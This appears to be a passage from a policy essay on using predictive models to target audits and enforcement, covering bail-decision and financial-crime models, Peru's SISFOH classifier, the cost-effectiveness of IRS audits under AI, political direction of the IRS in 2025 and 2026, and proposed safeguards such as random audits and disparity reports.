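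Given a random failure and a random decision that was not a failure, the model gives the failure the higher score 79% of the time. The team calls this a substantial improvement on the tools that score defendants, one of which reaches 66.4% on the same measure. But those tools predict a different event, which may be harder to predict. Whether people can pay bail depends heavily on how much money they have, so a model could do well by identifying poor defendants without learning much about judges. The team also doesn't report whether it measured the 79% on cases kept out of the training data.

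What the model counts as a failure is also open to dispute. If a judge reviews a detention properly and has good reason to continue it, the model still counts the case as a failure, much as the IRS counts an unanswered letter as an error. The model also ignores mistaken releases, so a court that disciplined judges based on this score would give them a reason to release everyone, including people likely to hurt someone.

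The history of the data is better evidence for Nader's argument than the model's accuracy is. The researchers had obtained court records to study judges' bail decisions, but the state paused the study because it thought the questions were too politically risky. The researchers later reused the records for the model. Meyer, Horowitz and colleagues (2022) found little other work on tools that reverse risk assessment in this way. They suggest that such tools could warn people whom the courts are likely to treat unjustly, or alert judges to cases that need another look.

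### A crime map of the financial district

In 2017 the magazine The New Inquiry launched White Collar Crime Risk Zones, an app that predicts financial crime block by block, as some police software does for street crime. Clifton, Lavigne and Tseng write in *Predicting Financial Crime* that they trained its model on cases going back to 1964 from FINRA, which regulates US brokers. The inputs include the locations of investment advisers, liquor licences and tax-exempt organisations. They also averaged the photographs of 7,000 finance executives to produce an image of a typical suspect for each area.

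Lavigne told BuzzFeed News that the app was "both a troll and totally sincere", and that financial crime doesn't depend on location. The training data link each case to the address of the person or firm responsible, so the map largely shows where the finance industry has its offices. The app's reported accuracy of 90.12% means little unless we know how common the crimes are. If 5% of blocks had a recorded case, a model that never predicted a case would be 95% accurate.

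Both projects show that the methods work as readily on data about powerful people as on data about poor people, and that someone has to choose whom to score. The evidence that an agency using such a model would find more wrongdoing comes from the simulations on Brazilian municipalities and American workplaces, not from either project.

### What a government can see

Cordella and Gualdi (2026), in *AI public value creation*, argue that an algorithmic system can change what a government regards as a problem. They studied SISFOH, which Peru uses to classify households by poverty and decide who qualifies for support. Officials first have to turn poverty into data and sort the data into fixed categories. These categories then affect who seems to deserve help and how officials justify their decisions, according to LSE's *How algorithms shape who the state sees*. Cordella and Gualdi call the result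 "lock-in", because the software contains a definition of need that elected politicians find hard to revise.

Journalists writing for GIJN, a network of investigative reporters, found that flaws in SISFOH had cut people off from a pension programme even though their living conditions hadn't really improved. They also note that the system isn't advanced AI, so a government can have this problem without sophisticated software.

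The American tax data fit the argument quite well. The EITC has an official error rate that politicians can quote, while nobody has a comparable figure for partnerships. Still, one case study can't show how common lock-in is, and some agencies have changed course. The IRS more than halved its EITC audits in a year, and Rotterdam and Amsterdam abandoned their models.

### If complex audits became cheaper

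The practical argument for AI is that tools that read accounts and trace ownership could cut the staff time complex cases take, which might make it worthwhile for agencies to check more of them. This is plausible, but the effect depends on how much AI reduces the cost of complex audits compared with simple ones.

In the earlier example, return A (credits for children) has an expected $4,500 in unpaid tax and costs $23.09 to audit, while return B (a small business) has an expected $12,000 and costs $369.70. Let s be the share of an audit's cost that AI removes. B becomes the better use of money only if

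12,000 ÷ [369.70 × (1 − s for B)] > 4,500 ÷ [23.09 × (1 − s for A)]

If AI doesn't lower the cost of auditing A, it has to cut the cost of auditing B by more than 83% for B to overtake A. The required cut is about 77% using the published average costs that include overheads, which are $564 for an audit by letter and $6,418 for one in person. If AI cuts both costs by the same percentage, A keeps its lead however large the cut.

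The number of cheap cases also matters. The table shows what an agency with $36,970 to spend on audits would do if it always chose those with the highest yield per dollar and had plenty of tax returns like B.

| Effect of AI on costs | Plenty of returns like A | Only 1,000 returns like A |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1,600 audits of A, none of B | 1,000 of A, 37 of B |
| Halves the cost of both | 3,200 of A, none of B | 1,000 of A, 137 of B |
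| Cuts only B's cost, by 90% | None of A, 1,000 of B | None of A, 1,000 of B |

The main disagreement is in the middle row. People who expect AI to shift scrutiny towards powerful actors assume either that the agency will run out of cases that cost little to check, or that AI will help much more with the expensive ones. Others predict that if checks cost less, agencies will do more of them on the people they already check.

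For EITC claims, the rival prediction looks stronger. About 22% of EITC returns raised a warning sign in 2008 to 2015. If the same share applied to the 28.3 million claimants of 2014, the IRS had roughly 15 flagged returns for each one it audited. Auditing returns further down the list would bring in less, but at the costs above, auditing a claim with an expected error of only $750 would be as good a use of money as auditing return B.

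Experience with benefit checks supports the same conclusion. South Africa's bank checks and Australia's Robodebt reached huge numbers of people because each check took almost no work. However, these systems were much simpler than a language model and couldn't have examined a partnership's accounts.

An agency can decide in advance how many audits of each type to open, instead of ranking every case by return per dollar. The IRS already does this, and in fiscal 2024 it started about two-thirds more audits of people with incomes above $400,000. If Congress or managers reserve staff for complex cases, using AI to read the documents lets those staff finish more of them, however little it costs to send a letter to an EITC claimant.

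Even then, the agency needs data that reveal the wrongdoing and examiners who can tell whether the software has interpreted a transaction correctly. The IRS has lost many of the staff who could do this. The model's target has to cover all the unpaid tax, or more broadly all the harm, and not just errors in credits. The agency also needs the legal power to get answers in time, because AI can speed up the reading but can't make a partnership reply to a letter.

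### Errors, false accusations and resistance

Errors in benefit payments are expensive, costing about $20 billion a year for the EITC alone. A programme known for errors may also lose public support, so the credit's supporters have reason to want checks too. These reasons justify some checks but don't settle how many. Governments can also prevent errors without checking anyone more often, as France is trying to do with automatic income declarations.

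False accusations can hurt firms and officials as well as benefit claimants. Examiners spend hundreds of hours on a large partnership audit, and the firm has to pay people to respond to them. A mayor whom a model labels as probably corrupt could lose an election before an auditor arrives. Agencies can limit the damage by treating a score as a reason to investigate and keeping it confidential until they have evidence. They could do the same for benefit claimants, but the IRS usually freezes a claimant's credit before it has established any error, and claimants are more likely than large firms to need a refund to pay the rent. Small business owners and junior officials may be in a much weaker position than large firms or mayors, so not everyone such a model would select is powerful.

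Wealthy taxpayers can also adapt by paying for more layers of ownership or by arranging their accounts so that a model doesn't flag them. Random audits make the second tactic harder, but they do little against ownership layers that examiners can't see through.

Politics may be a bigger obstacle than litigation. Few large partnership audits reach the IRS's appeals office, but Congress took back most of the money it had given the agency in 2022. That reversal shows how quickly a programme of expensive audits can lose its funding, though it doesn't prove that wealthy taxpayers lobbied for the cuts. Losing staff to such cuts is harder to recover from than a failed pilot, because an agency can't easily replace examiners with years of experience.

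### Political direction of the IRS in 2025 and 2026

An agency able to investigate powerful people can also investigate the government's opponents, and recent events have made this objection the hardest to dismiss. In September 2025, after the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies including the IRS to pursue the finances of "antifa", a loose left-wing movement, and of domestic terrorists. In December, Pam Bondi, then the attorney general, told law enforcement in a memo to map the funders of "Antifa-aligned extremists" and pursue tax crimes. Two Democratic senators describe both documents in a letter published by the Senate Finance Committee (2026) and argue that the orders confuse terrorism with political views such as "anti-capitalism".

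An IRS spokesperson confirmed to CBS News that the agency's criminal investigators were working with the FBI to investigate people and organisations that may be funding terrorism or political violence. Frank Bisignano, the agency's chief executive, told senators in April 2026 that 15 IRS employees were working on the effort at the Justice Department, according to Bloomberg Government's *IRS Moves Workers to DOJ for Domestic Terrorism Task Force* (2026).

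In November 2026 the New York Times reported on an internal memo showing that the IRS had opened at least four criminal investigations as part of the crackdown on left-wing groups. The pages the newspaper saw don't identify the subjects, and the investigations' current status is unknown, according to Political Wire's *IRS Opens Criminal Probes Into Left-Wing Groups* (2026). *The IRS Has Launched at Least 4 Criminal Probes Into Left-Wing Groups* (Walker, 2026) recounts that the memo also describes how IRS officials reviewed the finances of people protesting outside an immigration jail in Newark, including their records on the payment app Venmo. The officials also looked at organisations that the administration believed were funding the protests.

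Other reports rely on anonymous sources. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that a senior IRS official had drawn up a list of possible targets that included major Democratic donors, and that the administration planned to weaken the role of IRS lawyers in criminal cases (beSpacific reproduces the passage). The New York Post reported in August 2026 that Treasury officials were reviewing the tax-exempt status of left-leaning organisations, including the Open Society Foundations, and wanted to finish much of the review before the midterm elections.

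Bisignano denies political influence. He testified that the IRS had "never" acted on the president's criticism of his opponents, and an April letter from Rep. Doggett's office (2026) records that he had committed "100 percent" against such audits. The letter included sixteen questions for him, none of which he had answered by September, according to a follow-up from the same office.

The public evidence therefore shows that the president ordered a campaign defined partly by ideology, that the IRS joined it and that the IRS opened investigations. It doesn't show whether the subjects broke the law, and it doesn't show that the IRS used its audit models to choose them.

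President Trump also gained protection from audits in May 2026, when the Justice Department settled a $10 billion lawsuit that he, his sons and the Trump Organization had brought over the leak of his tax returns. The terms shield them from audits of returns filed before 19 May (Lee, 2026, *Todd Blanche Kept Trump's Tax Audit Shield*). It isn't publicly known whether an older dispute about a Chicago skyscraper is still open, but if it is, Trump could avoid a bill of more than $100 million. The department says the shield covers only the parties to the case and only past returns.

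In July a federal judge called the lawsuit an exercise in self-dealing and barred Trump from using the deal to avoid investigation of past filings. Lee reports that she didn't explicitly overturn the deal, although Deese (2026) is headlined *Judge voids Trump IRS immunity deal and imposes sanctions*. In September an appeals court refused to block the sanctions she had imposed (Gardenswartz, 2026, *Appeals court rejects bid to block sanctions*). The government has since asked the appeals court to reverse her order, Law360 reports.

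### What the law forbids

Section 7217 of the US tax code makes it a crime for the president, the vice president, their staff and most cabinet members to ask the IRS, even indirectly, to start or stop an audit of a particular taxpayer. IRS employees who receive such a request must report it to the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA). Anyone who wilfully breaks the rule faces up to five years in prison. Section 6103 restricts who may see tax returns.

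The ban has gaps. It doesn't apply to the attorney general, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the law, and both the December memo and the audit shield came from the Justice Department. Public Citizen, a campaign group, argues that a settlement preventing audits of the president would still break the law, because IRS policy is to always examine a president's returns. The ban also refers to a "particular taxpayer", so it may not cover an order to investigate a whole political movement.

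Enforcement depends on employees who are willing to report their superiors. Brookings' *Nonpartisanship* reports that in an autumn 2025 survey, fewer than 20% of Treasury staff were confident they could report a violation without retaliation. It also reports that 173 Treasury posts are due to lose civil service protection.

All this is a serious argument against giving the IRS better tools for tracing money. Software that traces a profit through 20 layers of partnerships could also trace a donation to a protest group. But the government started this campaign with a presidential order and a small team, so keeping AI out of ordinary audits would not have prevented it. Both parties have reason to worry. In their letter, the senators recall the 2013 controversy over how the IRS treated conservative groups applying for tax exemption, which led to a two-year bipartisan Senate investigation.

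### Proposed safeguards

Random audits at every income level would give an agency evidence about people its models overlook, and Henderson and colleagues' partly random method would limit the loss of revenue. To measure an error rate of about 20% to within four percentage points, an agency needs about 400 random audits in each income group. That would be around a sixth of the audits the IRS did of the top 0.01% of US taxpayers each year from 2006 to 2013. Examiners would also have to check the books of businesses these people own.

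Publishing the selection target would let outsiders see what an agency is trying to find. LSE's summary of the Peruvian research concludes that AI systems should stay open to scrutiny, revision and democratic challenge. Agencies worry that people will game a published model, but an agency can disclose what its model predicts without revealing the weights. France's family benefits agency has published its target and its code. The two senators asked the Treasury and the IRS what their criteria were for choosing tax-exempt organisations and whether anyone had used ideology to identify them.

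Disparity reports would show who gets checked, and the IRS has already agreed to calls from GAO and TIGTA for this kind of analysis. Useful reports would give audit rates by income and estimated race, and count unanswered letters separately from proven errors. They could also list how many high-scoring returns in each income group the agency left unaudited, since a count of audits alone would not reveal a decision to avoid auditing wealthy people.

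Independent control over which cases are audited matters most for preventing political abuse. IRS procedures already call for cases to be selected impartially and for the choices to be reviewed independently. The senators asked whether cases arising from the president's order go through those procedures, and whether anyone outside the IRS can force an examination over the objections of its career staff. An inspector whom the president can't easily dismiss could check this if the IRS provided a record of every case added to or removed from the audit list by hand, with the name of the person who made the change and the reason. Congress could also extend section 7217 to the attorney general and write the mandatory audit of presidents into law.
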